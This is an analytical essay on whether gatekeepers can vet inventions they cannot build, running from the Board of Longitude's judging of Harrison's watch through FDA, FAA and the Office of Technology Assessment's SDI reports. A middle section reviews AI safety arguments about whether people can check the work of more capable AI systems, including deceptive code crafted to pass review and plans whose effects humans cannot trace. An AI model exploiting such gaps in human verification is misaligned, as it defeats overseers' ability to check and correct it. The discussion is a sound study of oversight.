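# Can human institutions vet inventions they did not design and cannot fully understand?

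## Who vets new technology, and what judging it well means

Much new technology needs the consent of people who did not invent it. A company must get a regulator's approval before it sells a new drug, an aircraft maker must hold a certificate before its design carries passengers, and an inventor who wants exclusive rights must persuade a patent office. A gatekeeper is a body whose approval an invention needs before anyone can use, sell or protect it. Its staff usually could not have made the inventions they judge. The Board of Longitude was an early body to face this problem. It judged entries for a reward of up to £20,000, which the British government offered from 1714 for a way to find a ship's east–west position at sea.

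One candidate was a clock. The Earth turns one degree every four minutes, so a navigator who reads local time from the sun and the home port's time from a clock can work out how far east or west of home the ship is. The top reward required an error of no more than half a degree, or two minutes of time, on a voyage to the West Indies. Over a six-week passage, the clock had to drift by less than three seconds a day. John Harrison, a carpenter and self-taught clockmaker, brought his work to Edmond Halley, the Astronomer Royal and one of the commissioners. According to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?*, Halley received him warmly but felt unable to judge the work and sent him to a clockmaker, George Graham.

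Some thirty years later the Board faced H4, Harrison's fourth marine timekeeper, which looked like a large pocket watch at a time when nobody thought pocket watches could be precise. Harrison's son sailed with it to Jamaica in 1761. The minutes of the Board of Longitude record that the commissioners found the trial insufficient and ordered another voyage, but granted £2,500 anyway for an invention "of considerable Utility to the Public". On the second voyage, to Barbados in 1764, the watch was out by 38.4 seconds after seven weeks, which the Naval Historical Society of Australia converts to 9.6 geographical miles. The limit was thirty, and the Board agreed that the watch had met it. The Board then recommended that Parliament pay £10,000 once Harrison had explained how the watch worked, and the rest, less earlier payments, once other makers had produced watches as good. Harrison thought that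 he had won and that the commissioners had then changed the rules.

### The kinds of body

Technology-assessment offices study whether a technology is feasible and what its effects would be. Strictly speaking, they are not gatekeepers, because they can only advise and an inventor can ignore them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* describes the best-known example, which the US Congress created in 1972 and stopped funding in 1995.

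Drug and device regulators can reject new products. A central duty of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is to make sure that a new drug's benefits outweigh its risks, according to *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026). Drugs designed with AI, such as the lung drug rentosertib, face the same test. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) reports that none had full FDA approval as of October 2026.

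Safety certifiers check a design against written rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this for new airliners in a process called type certification. *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009) studies this process.

Patent offices ask narrower questions: whether an invention is new, whether it would have been obvious to a skilled person, and whether the application explains it well enough for others to make it. A patent does not certify that an invention is safe. It also requires an inventor, who must be human under US law. 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026) reports that the US patent office's guidance of November 2025 treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. The guidance does not bind the courts, which may strike down a patent if the record shows that no human conceived the invention.

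Standards bodies write specifications, which state precisely what an invention must do and must never do. A specification often has no legal force until a regulator or a large buyer requires it.

The Board of Longitude doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. It certified performance much as the FAA does and required disclosure as a patent office does. But it controlled only who received its money, so nobody needed its permission to take a clock to sea.

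### What "understanding" an invention can mean

People who complain that officials don't understand what they approve may mean any of several things, and the Harrison affair pulls them apart.

Officials may not know *why* an invention works. The Board of Longitude tried to learn this about Harrison's watch in August 1765, when Harrison took it apart at his home in Red Lion Square. According to notes transcribed by James Stanley, the session began on the 14th. On the 22nd, seven examiners signed a certificate attesting that Harrison had explained the principles to their "entire Satisfaction" and that the drawings matched the parts. Harrison later reprinted the certificate in *Remarks on a Pamphlet Lately published by the Rev. Mr. Maskelyne*.

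Or they may not know *how the invention behaves*. They can learn this without opening it, by observing it at work in realistic conditions. The sea trials supplied this knowledge more than a year before anyone on the Board's side had looked inside.

Institutions may also not know *whether an invention meets a specification*, such as the half-degree accuracy set by the 1714 Longitude Act. They can find this out while knowing almost nothing about why the invention meets it. A proof checker, a small program that confirms each step of a formal proof, can establish that a proof reaches its stated theorem before any reader understands the idea behind it.

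Knowing how a machine behaves does not settle whether it meets the specification. In May 1766 the Board sent H4 to Greenwich, where Nevil Maskelyne, by then Astronomer Royal, tested it for ten months. The watch ran fast. Over one six-week stretch it gained 11 minutes and 50 seconds, or 16.9 seconds a day, and a navigator who took its reading at face value would have ended up almost three degrees out. But a navigator who knows that a watch gains 16.9 seconds a day can subtract them. What matters is that the rate stays constant, and Harrison maintained that on this footing the watch had kept within the Act's limits for any six weeks Maskelyne cared to choose, leaving aside hard frost and the trials in positions no ship would put it in. Maskelyne concluded that nobody could rely on it to within one degree over such a voyage. The two men were working from the same readings. Much of their quarrel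 was over whether to correct for the watch's rate, and from which readings to take that rate, which is a quarrel about the specification. (Harrison had every reason to prefer the kinder method, and left the calculations out of the pamphlet.)

A specification can also be the wrong one. A single watch that no one else could build and no captain could afford might have met the half-degree limit but done very little for navigation. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Proposal by the Board of Longitude to pay John Harrison* records that the Board wanted to withhold £10,000 until other timekeepers had passed a trial to the same half degree. The problem is more worrying in modern aviation, where Downer reports that people in the industry widely accept that a new airliner can satisfy all the rules and pass all its tests without being safe.

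### Building things and finding fault with them

Graham had design expertise, the knowledge of people who have built this kind of thing themselves. Halley did not, but his side could offer evaluation expertise, the separate skill of testing, questioning and finding faults in what others have built. To say how far a watch had strayed at Barbados, somebody had to know the island's true longitude, so the Board sent Maskelyne there to establish it by observing Jupiter's satellites, which a clockmaker's training does not teach.

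A typical mistake of testers who don't know a device's design is to measure its behaviour correctly but misidentify the cause, as Maskelyne seems to have done with Harrison's watch. The watch had kept close to true time on the Barbados voyage but gained nearly 20 seconds a day at Greenwich, and Maskelyne inferred that nobody could take it apart and reassemble it without changing its rate. His measurement was sound, but if Harrison is right, the rate had changed because Harrison altered it on purpose for an experiment, and restoring it after reassembly depended on putting one screw back where it came from. Harrison appealed to the watchmakers who had seen the watch in pieces, and wrote that on mechanics Maskelyne "knows little or nothing". Harrison was furious and had a stake in the dispute, but even if his account is discounted, a tester who sees a change in behaviour still needs someone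 who knows the mechanism to say what caused it.

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans make a related distinction, which Downer applies to regulators. "Contributory" expertise is what a person needs to take part in a technical field, and "interactional" expertise is enough familiarity to talk with those who do. A regulator with only interactional expertise can still tell which specialists are respected by their peers and whether serious people have doubts about a design. This knowledge about engineers is useful, but evaluation expertise, as used here, also requires the ability to test the machine itself.

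Designers differ from everyone else largely in their tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by doing the work and that documents do not fully convey. The Board's demand for copies was in effect a test for this knowledge. Harrison had handed over drawings and explanations under oath, and Thomas Mudge, one of the watchmakers present, told the House of Commons that he could make such watches as well as Harrison could, but the Board wanted to see it done. Harrison thought it absurd that he should have to train "every indifferent Workman in the Nation" before collecting the prize.

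Downer argues that FAA staff could not make informed judgements about a modern airliner even with infinite resources, because they lack the tacit knowledge, or "technical intimacy", that comes from working on it. His point about distance from the work is persuasive, but the claim about infinite resources is harder to accept on his evidence, which consists largely of official findings that FAA staff did not know particular systems well enough. Neglect would produce the same findings. Downer himself cites a review of the training records of 90 certification engineers, which found that 43% had received little or no technical training that directly supported certification. An agency that trained its engineers and hired people from design offices might still understand an airliner less well than the manufacturer, but these cases don't show how much less.

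### Two ways to be wrong

A gatekeeper makes a false approval when it passes an invention it should have stopped, and a false rejection when it stops or delays one it should have passed. Writers on drug regulation often call these Type I and Type II errors.

A hypothetical example shows how reviewers' accuracy and the rarity of dangerous designs interact. Suppose inventors submit 1,000 designs, of which 20 are dangerous, and reviewers catch 90% of the dangerous designs and wrongly flag 5% of the sound ones. They catch 18 dangerous designs, let 2 through, and flag 49 of the 980 sound ones. Only 18 of the 67 flagged designs, or 27%, are dangerous. The reviewers are good at their job, but dangerous designs are so rare that 5% of the sound ones outnumber 90% of the dangerous ones. If 200 of the 1,000 designs were dangerous, the same reviewers would flag 180 dangerous designs and 40 sound ones,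 and 82% of their flags would be right.

The reviewers judge 949 out of 1,000 applications correctly, while an office that approved every application unread would get 980 right. Review is worthwhile only because the two kinds of error do different amounts of harm. Compared with approving everything, it stops 18 dangerous designs but also 49 sound ones, so it is worthwhile if letting a dangerous design through does more than about 2.7 times the harm of stopping a sound one. That condition is easily met for an airliner but may not be for a drug against a fatal disease, so no single approval threshold can be right for every invention. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, a 2026 advocacy article against delay, cites an analysis in which the usual 2.5% threshold for accepting that a drug works is far too strict for pancreatic cancer, and the best balance of the two errors lies between 23.9%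 and 27.8%. Those figures depend on how one weighs the harms.

False rejection is harder to detect than the approval of a dangerous design. If a dangerous design passes and an aircraft crashes or patients fall ill, investigators can trace the harm to the approval. But nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if a rejected drug had been approved. Inventors' protests don't help identify false rejections either, because in the example the inventors of the 18 dangerous designs protest just as loudly as the inventors of the 49 sound ones.

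Testing conventions also guard more against false positives than false negatives. *The Burden of the “False‐Negatives” in Clinical Development* notes that trial designers conventionally accept a 10% or 20% chance of missing a real effect, and often run a much higher risk in small early trials. The usual allowance for a false positive is 5% or less. When a trial misses a real effect, the company may drop the drug before any regulator sees it. *Drug repurposing* reviews literature that describes such mistakes as harder to correct than false positives, which a rigorous regulator may still catch.

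Comparing countries can reveal some false rejections. *FDA Drug Approval*, a 1980 report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, put the average approval time at 20 months, of which the FDA accounted for 17, and noted that other countries had approved some important drugs faster. This shows a delay, but whether the delay was a mistake depends on what the FDA found in the extra months of review.

### Scoring a gatekeeper

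Scoring a vetting body properly requires knowing what became of the things it rejected. Researchers can check this for grant competitions, because scientists who lose go on publishing, but not for a reactor that was never built. *Does the Committee Peer Review Select the Best Applicants for Funding?* checked two programmes of the European Molecular Biology Organization, and classed 48% of the rejections in one and 32% in the other as errors. Not all of these errors reflect bad judgement, since money was short and most applicants had to lose.

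The record of approved inventions does not, by itself, help much in judging how well an office vets them. In the worked example, an outsider sees 933 approved designs and 2 disasters. An office that received 933 designs, 2 of them bad, and approved them all without checking would have the same record. Perhaps for this reason, scholars tend to measure something easier. Forrest and colleagues screened 10,226 publications for empirical studies of what, besides clinical evidence, influences FDA approvals. Of the 15 they found, 10 used the speed of approval as a primary outcome, rather than the decision or its quality.

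Hindsight also distorts how we judge gatekeepers. *When Public Health Goes Wrong* presents Daniel Carpenter and Michael Ting's argument that a drug's withdrawal does not prove its approval was an error, if the approval process could not have detected the harm and the regulator then monitored for it properly. Gatekeepers who said "not yet" deserve the same fairness. In the popular story, Harrison's watch H4 lost only 5.1 seconds on the way to Jamaica and petty officials refused to pay. Ocean Navigator finds no good evidence for the 5.1 seconds. According to Harrison's own pamphlet, one of the three official computations from that voyage favoured the watch and the other two proved nothing, which seems a decent reason to hold another trial.

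A usable test of a gatekeeper therefore has two parts: whether it found something material that the inventor had missed or hidden, and whether its verdict held up, judged both by what it could have known at the time and by what happened afterwards. A finding is material if it would change a sensible person's decision. The first part rules out the rubber stamp, which gets 98% of its verdicts right but finds nothing.

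The Board of Longitude does poorly on findings. History Today's *Longitude* reports that Harrison's first sea clock seems to have reached Lisbon on its 1730s trial with an error far too large to win the prize, and that this went unreported at the time. The commissioners paid £500 towards an improved clock. The Greenwich test did show H4 going wrong in frost, but Harrison says he had already told Maskelyne that he had never tried it at freezing point. *The Birth of the Board of Longitude* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute over adequate testing, the judging of trials, disclosure and replicability, with accusations of self-interest. The Board's case was strongest on replicability, because one superb watch had not yet given sailors a method. Harrison guessed that the price could fall to about £100 within a very few years. According to Royal Museums Greenwich, marine chronometers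 were at first very expensive and spread slowly, and ships adopted them more widely at the start of the 1800s, after later clockmakers had simplified the design.

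## Whether checking an invention is easier than making it

Harrison needed some thirty years to arrive at H4, and the Barbados trial took seven weeks. If checking is usually that much easier than inventing, a small office of outsiders can keep up with a whole industry, even though its staff could not have built what they judge. Any defence of outside review depends on something like this assumption. Much of the recent argument over it comes from AI researchers, who want to know whether people could check the work of machines more capable than themselves, but most of their examples are ordinary, such as puzzles, fridges and computer code.

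### Puzzles with answers that are easy to check

A sudoku is a partly filled nine-by-nine grid, which the solver must complete so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9. With 50 squares blank, there are 9<sup>50</sup> ways to fill them, a number with 48 digits. Good solvers skip nearly all of these, but they still have to search. Somebody checking a finished grid only has to look at each square three times, once each for its row, column and box. That takes 243 glances, and a larger grid would still take three per square.

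Computer scientists put puzzles like this in a class called NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if, whenever the answer is yes, some piece of evidence lets a computer confirm it quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. For the question "can this grid be completed?", the evidence is a completed grid. Another class, P, holds the questions that a computer can answer quickly without being given any evidence. Most computer scientists believe that some questions in NP are outside P, so their answers are quick to check but slow to find, though nobody has proved this.

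The definition covers only proofs that a solution exists. A finished grid is such a proof for a puzzle, but no single grid can show that a puzzle has no solution.

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, builds on the same asymmetry in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). His "verifier's law" is that the ease of training an AI system to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He lists five conditions: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a checker can judge any one solution in seconds, it can judge many at the same time, its verdicts closely match the solutions' real quality, and it can rank solutions by quality instead of only passing or failing them. One of his examples, which meets all five, is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side one. Google's AlphaEvolve works on problems of this kind by proposing answers and keeping the best.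 Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that meets all five conditions.

Wei doesn't think checking is always easier than making. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the sum. Someone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years. He also points out that people can make a task easier to check by preparing for it, as when a teacher writes an answer key or a programmer writes test cases.

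Most inventions that gatekeepers review are more like the diet than the hexagons. But Wei's conditions are for training an AI system, and a gatekeeper can manage with less. Training requires verdicts on a huge number of attempts, whereas a drug regulator needs one right verdict on one drug and can wait for it. A review can be worthwhile even if it is slow, expensive and hard to scale, but only if people agree on what counts as good and have a test that measures it.

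Wei's example of a website like Instagram is also less simple than he suggests. Such a site takes engineers years to write, and he thinks any layperson can quickly verify that it works properly. A layperson can verify that the photographs load, but wouldn't think to check whether someone could get users' passwords by sending the site a cleverly malformed request.

### The objection that people pick checkable examples

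John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, accepts the mathematics but objects to what people conclude from it. People who say that checking is easier than making tend to have in mind tasks like solving equations or guessing passwords. Those tasks are in NP, and a problem is in NP only if its answers are easy to check. The examples therefore show only that checking is easier than solving among problems that are easy to check. They give a reviewer no reason to expect that the next invention will be easy to check.

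For some tasks, checking is harder than making. A beginner can write a one-line program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell, for every program, whether it stops. Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial question about what programs do. In his newsletter Computer Things, Hillel Wayne concludes that nobody can build a perfect bug finder. He adds that this limit applies to the general case, and that in a narrow domain with known kinds of input, people can often get an answer if they put in the work.

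Commenters replied that a reviewer can reject an invention that is hard to check and ask for one that is easier. A customer who orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receives one that measures 6.0000001 inches could buy a very fine ruler, but it is simpler to ask for a taller pile. Similarly, a reviewer who receives a program that stops only if it finds a contradiction in arithmetic can ask for one that clearly stops.

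This is a good reply, and it describes how gatekeepers often work. The applicant has to make the case clear, as Harrison had to when the Board of Longitude asked him to explain his watch. Reviewers who work this way may reject sound inventions that have no simple explanation. They also have to notice when something is unclear. Wentworth answered that an adversary would look for a program that *seems* plainly to stop but doesn't.

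The argument there turned to evidence. Commenters asked for an example of a security hole that outsiders would struggle to confirm even after someone had pointed it out, and one reported that entries to a contest for deceptive code were fairly easy to see through once explained. Wentworth said that people would rarely notice such holes even if they were common, so not having seen any proves little. The commenter responded that one can look for holes that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred, and that in software an attacker can settle the dispute by breaking in. I think the commenter has the better argument, but only about confirming a fault that somebody has already found.

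*Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, also supports the view that checking is easier. It compares finding true statements about a program with checking statements that someone else supplies, and formalizes the common belief that finding them is harder. It also proves a version of Rice's theorem for both tasks, so even checking has no method that always succeeds.

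### Fridges and contracted code

Wentworth later extended the argument from computer science to things he had bought, including a keyboard, a desk, a water bottle and a refrigerator. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he claims that if he researched any one of them in depth, he would usually find a flaw that makes his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Because he didn't know to look for the flaw when he bought the product, it didn't affect his choice, and the manufacturer had no reason to remove it. His example in the comments is a sore neck, which takes some examination to trace to a screen at the wrong height.

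Suppose a customer pays a programmer for part of an app, receives a large block of C code, and wants to check it. Software tools can prove that the code does the job and has no security holes, but the customer must first write an exact specification. Wentworth thinks this takes as much work as writing the code, if the customer understands the job well enough to specify it at all. Even then, he expects a security specialist to distrust the assumptions that went into the proof.

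Both examples assume that much of expertise is knowing which questions to ask. A customer can see that a program runs, but an experienced programmer also asks whether the next person will be able to read and change it. In *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* (2020), Wentworth applies this to Jeff Bezos, then the world's richest man. Somebody may know how to turn a billion dollars into a cure for cancer within five years, but Bezos cannot tell that person from the thousands who wrongly believe they know. On this view, money doesn't help much, because choosing whom to hire poses the same problem.

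Several commenters thought Wentworth had attacked the wrong claim, because checking an invention can be hard and still be easier than making it. One wrote that hidden flaws in a fridge are relevant only if building a better fridge from scratch would be easier than noticing them. Another observed that anyone can tell whether a bottle is watertight without knowing how to make one. A third divided hard-to-check work into two kinds. The first leaves the reviewer unsure, and it does little damage because the reviewer can reject it or ask for an explanation. The second is more dangerous because the reviewer feels sure about the work but has misjudged it. This commenter expected such cases to be rare with a good reviewer but admitted that some bugs still get through.

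Wentworth responded with a narrower claim. He argued that even if most of an invention's properties are easy to check, checking them will not make it safe if its safety also depends on one that nobody can check.

The narrow claim is much harder to answer than the one about household goods, and it bears more directly on gatekeepers. Unlike a shopper, who buys one fridge in a decade and spends an afternoon choosing it, a regulator reviews one application after another, remembers what went wrong with earlier ones, and can employ people who know what to ask. If Wentworth is right about shoppers, that is a reason to have regulators. But a regulator that has checked a thousand properties of an aircraft and missed the one that matters is in the position Wentworth describes.

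### Plans from a more capable designer

People disagree more sharply when the designer is far more capable than the checker. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued the pessimistic side in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will kill everyone. He thinks survival requires a "pivotal act", an action large enough to stop anyone else from building a lethal system. Item 30 concerns whether people could have an AI system plan such an act and then check the plan.

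He argues that people cannot perform a pivotal act today, so a plan for one must rest on things the AI system has worked out and they have not. They therefore can't use their own knowledge to trace what the plan would do. If they could trace all its effects, the system would be weaker than they are in that field. He concludes that there is "no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable" and that people could use to save the world safely after checking it.

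Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, called the claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident" in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He said it was a poor match for practical experience in research and development, "where verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". When a reader asked for examples, he said that a mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to produce one, and that physicists can confirm that general relativity explains what they observe far more easily than they could have invented it. He also said that testing a graphics chip is much easier than building one, at least for somebody who can run experiments on it.

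He said software is easier to check than to write if the checker can use it and its author explains it clearly and writes good tests. Papers in machine learning often contain too little data for a proper check, and reviewers may need independent replications or a look at the code. So checking takes less effort when the maker cooperates. Other readers argued that nobody can generalise from honest work to work designed to deceive. Even honest mistakes can escape checkers, as when mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before one of them found the flaw.

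Neither man's argument fully supports his conclusion. Christiano draws on fields where makers and checkers have roughly similar ability, which tells us little about cases where the gap is very large. Yudkowsky concludes too quickly that people who can't trace an invention's effects can't check it. Elsewhere in the list he remarks that someone from the thirteenth century could study the design of an air conditioner and still not understand why the air comes out cold. He is right, but that person could switch it on and feel the air. They could not, however, foresee that some of the gases used in such machines would one day damage the ozone layer.

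### "It works" and "it never does harm"

As with the sudoku, one claim about the air conditioner is easier to prove than another. A single example proves that it works at least once. The claim that it never does harm covers every circumstance in which anyone might use it, so no run of successful tests proves that claim unless the tester has a reason to think that the untested cases resemble the tested ones.

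Driving a forty-tonne lorry across a bridge shows that it can carry forty tonnes today. The public needs to know that it will not fall under any permitted load, in any likely wind, after decades of rust. Engineers do not need to test every one of these conditions, because they know how stress grows with load. A bridge that holds forty tonnes, for example, will hold thirty. But the lorry test does not show how the bridge will behave in a wind that sets the deck swinging.

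Showing that a drug works requires comparing groups of patients, because a patient who takes it and recovers might have recovered anyway. Showing that it is safe is harder, because the claim must also cover people unlike those in the trial, people taking other medicines, children not yet born, and effects that appear years later. A drug that was correctly shown to work can therefore still turn out to be harmful.

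Testing a program on every possible input can take far longer than testing it on one. A routine that accepts two whole numbers, each stored in 32 bits, has 2<sup>64</sup> possible pairs of inputs. One run can show that it gives a right answer for one pair, but a computer testing a billion pairs every second would need about 585 years to try them all. A mathematical proof can cover all the pairs at once, and a proof checker can confirm it, but the proof only shows that the routine meets the specification somebody wrote.

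Gatekeepers can also narrow the range of cases that a claim has to cover. Many website operators don't let visitors post raw HTML, the code that web pages are made of, because it is hard to tell whether a given piece of it is harmless. They accept a much simpler notation instead, which lets visitors make text bold and add links but gives them far fewer ways to do damage. This restricts what visitors can post, but it lets the operators check whether a post is harmless. Regulators do something similar when they license a drug only for certain patients.

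Much of the disagreement between the optimists and the pessimists comes from mixing the two claims. Christiano's graphics chip and his theory of gravity mostly have to work, while Wentworth's contracted code must contain no holes and Yudkowsky's plan must not kill anyone. Even "this fridge is the best one for me" is a claim about every other fridge. Faults are easier to check because one example is enough to prove that a bridge can fall, so a critic who has found the weak point can usually show it to others. That is the best argument for letting many people look for faults in a design, including people (or machines) whom the gatekeeper doesn't fully trust. But confirming ten faults is no evidence that there isn't an eleventh.

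### An economy short of checkers

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn the dispute into a question of cost. They imagine all the tasks in an economy lined up from the easiest to automate to the hardest. The cost of having AI do a task is its difficulty divided by the available computing power, a quantity that in the full model also includes accumulated knowledge. The cost of having a person verify the result is

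wage × time until the truth comes out ÷ the checker's experience.

Firms give a task to AI when that costs less than paying a person to do it. They can afford to verify the result only when that costs less than a fixed budget, which stands for the most anyone will pay for safety on that task.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI can cheaply do the easiest 40% of tasks and people have the budget to check the easiest 50%. Suppose also that the harder a task is to automate, the longer its results take to show. People can then check everything AI does. If computing power doubles, AI does 80% of tasks while people can still check only 50%, so 30% go unchecked. If the checkers' experience then falls by a fifth, the same budget covers only 40%, and half of what AI does goes unchecked. A law that doubled the budget, for instance by making firms pay for the harm they cause, would let people check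 the whole 80%.

The model includes a fall in experience, because people learn to check by doing routine work and AI automates that work first. Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Firms also have a reason to use unchecked output, because they keep the gains while other people bear much of the risk. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, quotes Catalini describing the result as "technical debt accumulating behind the scenes".

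These conclusions depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The core version takes wages, budgets and the growth of computing power as given. AI could also do the checking, but the model applies a large penalty for that because the AI doing the work and the AI checking it may share blind spots. The size of this penalty is assumed, though people can measure how well AI reviewers perform.

The formula also makes the cost of checking proportional to the time a harm takes to appear, because the verifier is answerable for the outcome all that time. If a harm takes ten years to appear, checking costs ten times what it would if the harm appeared after one year. That may suit an investor who backs a company, but it fits a drug regulator less well, since a regulator can approve a drug and watch for harm while its staff work on other things.

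A more basic difficulty is that some of the scarcity of human verification in the model follows from how it is defined. Once a machine can carry out a check, such as running an automatic test on a program, that check counts as ordinary machine work, and human verification is whatever remains. Wentworth complained that NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check, and this definition has the opposite effect because it leaves people with only the hard checks.

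Catalini and colleagues argue that people can use AI to predict the shapes of proteins or find mathematical proofs because they can confirm the answer without working out how the machine reached it. They call this easy verification. As an example of the opposite, they cite thalidomide, which chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term side effects. But their model gives each task a single measure of how hard it is to check, and thalidomide needed at least two, because its sedative effect was easy to confirm and its effect on unborn children was not.

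## Expert panels that advise legislatures: the Office of Technology Assessment

In 1963 the US senator Edward Bartlett complained that when congressional committees wanted expert advice on a scientific programme, they often got it from the scientists who had conceived the programme and would spend the money. Congress had to vote on missile defences, supersonic airliners and an Alaskan oil pipeline, and the president's agencies employed far more people who could explain them than Congress did. Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment, which began work in 1974, so that it would have its own experts to check such projects. The office could only advise, and the law barred it from running laboratories, pilot plants or test facilities, as the Congressional Research Service notes, so its staff had to judge technology by reading and asking questions.

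### How the office reached a judgement

Only the chair of a congressional committee, the office's governing board or its director could start a full assessment. In practice, a committee's chair and its senior member from the other party usually made the request together. But *Reassessing the Office of Technology* (Warner, 1984), a critique for the conservative Heritage Foundation, describes the office's staff suggesting topics to committees, which then "requested" the studies.

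Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, sat on the board of the Office of Technology Assessment. They decided which studies went ahead and voted on whether to release the finished reports. In a 1994 speech, included in the office's electronic archive *The OTA Legacy*, assistant director Peter Blair explained that a vote to release a report certified only that the staff had considered all the relevant interests and obtained outside review. He told of a board member who voted to release a report on the textile industry and the next day issued a press release attacking some of its options. Blair thought the member had acted properly in both cases.

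A typical team had a project director, a senior analyst and a research assistant, and used contractors for the larger analyses. It worked with an advisory panel of 12 to 20 people, including engineers, scientists and representatives of industry, labour and consumers. The panel met two or three times to criticise the plan and the drafts. Nobody asked its members to agree, because, Blair reasoned, if the experts could have agreed on what to do, Congress probably wouldn't have needed the study. The team also sent drafts to outside reviewers, sometimes as many as a hundred. It could reject their criticisms, but according to Warner it had to send the director and the board a memo listing the main ones and its answers.

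The finished report set out options and their likely consequences but seldom recommended one, so members of both parties could use it. Seldom recommending an option also made the office harder to prove wrong, because there was rarely a recommendation that could turn out badly.

An assessment usually took 18 to 24 months and cost about $500,000, not counting overheads. From 1985 Congress capped the permanent staff at 143, and temporary recruits brought the total to about 200. Of the research staff, 58% had doctorates. The budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, and over its lifetime the office produced about 750 documents, including background papers and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. (Its own publications disagree about how many outsiders helped. *The OTA Legacy* gives nearly 5,000 a year, while the Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report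 to the Congress* (1996) has a figure of up to 1,500 in some years.)

Early on, the staff of the Office of Technology Assessment wrote in *Technology Assessment in Business and Government* (1977), a summary of hearings, that assessors must understand a technology "fully and completely". They also called assessment more of an art than a scientific discipline. The second remark better describes the office's best-known case, because much of the technology involved did not yet exist.

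### Star Wars before it had a design

In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) or "Star Wars", explored ways to destroy Soviet missiles in flight, often from satellites. The office commissioned a first study from Ashton Carter, a former employee then at MIT. Carter held high security clearances and spent three days at Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, where scientists briefed him on an X-ray laser. His paper appeared in April 1984. Warner quotes its conclusion that the prospect of success with beam weapons was "so remote" that neither the public nor policymakers should count on it.

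The Defense Department asked the office to withdraw the paper, citing "numerous errors". The office's director, John Gibbons, asked three outsiders to review both the paper and the department's criticisms, and they told him not to withdraw it. Warner objects that all three were unsympathetic to missile defence. His objections about procedure are stronger. Carter's study was a "background paper", which did not need the board's approval, and it cost $29,700, $300 less than the director could spend without asking the board. The board never formally reviewed it, yet politicians and commentators cited it as the official verdict. None of this shows that Carter was wrong, but the office's claim to fairness rested on its process, and it had skipped much of that process on a fiercely partisan subject.

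The Office of Technology Assessment published the full assessment, *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies*, in 1985. The assessment's advisory panel included Carter and the former defence secretary Robert McNamara, but also managers from Lockheed and Martin Marietta, and Frederick Seitz, a physicist who later chaired the SDI's science advisory committee. While the study was under way, Warner counted about four opponents of the programme for every sympathiser.

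The staff said they meant to "illuminate, rather than adjudicate" the debate, but they did adjudicate some of it. They concluded that no defence could assure the survival of the US population if the Soviet Union was determined to prevent it, and added that the Reagan administration seemed to agree. They also judged that the technology for defending missile silos, a much easier job, was fairly well developed. They declined to guess at cost or overall effectiveness. No known physical law ruled out the components, but nobody had officially proposed a design whose cost could be estimated. To show readers how much such a defence would involve, the staff made up a five-level system, which they warned was not a prediction. Its computers might have to track hundreds of thousands of objects at once.

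### The 1988 report

By 1986 the programme had a design that outsiders could examine. Congress ordered a study of whether the system and its software were feasible, and whether the system could survive an attack by an enemy with comparable technology. The panel for the Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) again mixed contractors, such as Hughes and McDonnell Douglas, with critics. One critic was David Parnas, a computer scientist who had resigned from an SDI advisory panel because he thought nobody could ever trust the software. The programme's chief scientist was an observer. SDI staff commented on the drafts, and the report includes their objections alongside the findings, which is close to what Warner had asked for in 1984.

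The office delivered a secret version of its report in August 1987 and spent months arguing with the Defense Department over what the public could read. The department withheld the last three chapters, which dealt with ways to defeat the system. The office protested in the preface that an adversary would have learned nothing new from the chapters and that withholding them stifled debate.

The staff thought that, under very optimistic assumptions, the United States might deploy a first phase of missile defense between 1995 and 2000. Rockets in orbit would attack missiles as they rose, and rockets from the ground would attack warheads in space. Together they might destroy from a few to a modest fraction of the Soviet warheads.

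The programme's managers answered that a defence need not stop most warheads if it chooses well what to protect. The office illustrated this with an example in which 2,000 warheads attack 1,000 targets, with one warhead aimed at each of 500 targets and three at each of the other 500. The defence has 1,000 interceptors that never miss. If it picks warheads at random, it stops half of them. Half of the lightly attacked targets then survive, and one in eight of the heavily attacked ones (½ × ½ × ½), or about 312 targets in all. If it first works out where the warheads are going, it can save all 500 lightly attacked targets with 500 interceptors and use the rest, three at a time, to save another 166, for a total of 666, more than twice as many.

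The defence depends on sensors that can tell warheads from decoys, and nobody had shown that they could. If, in the same example, nine convincing decoys travelled with every warhead, the defence would need ten interceptors to save even a lightly attacked target, and it would save 100 targets.

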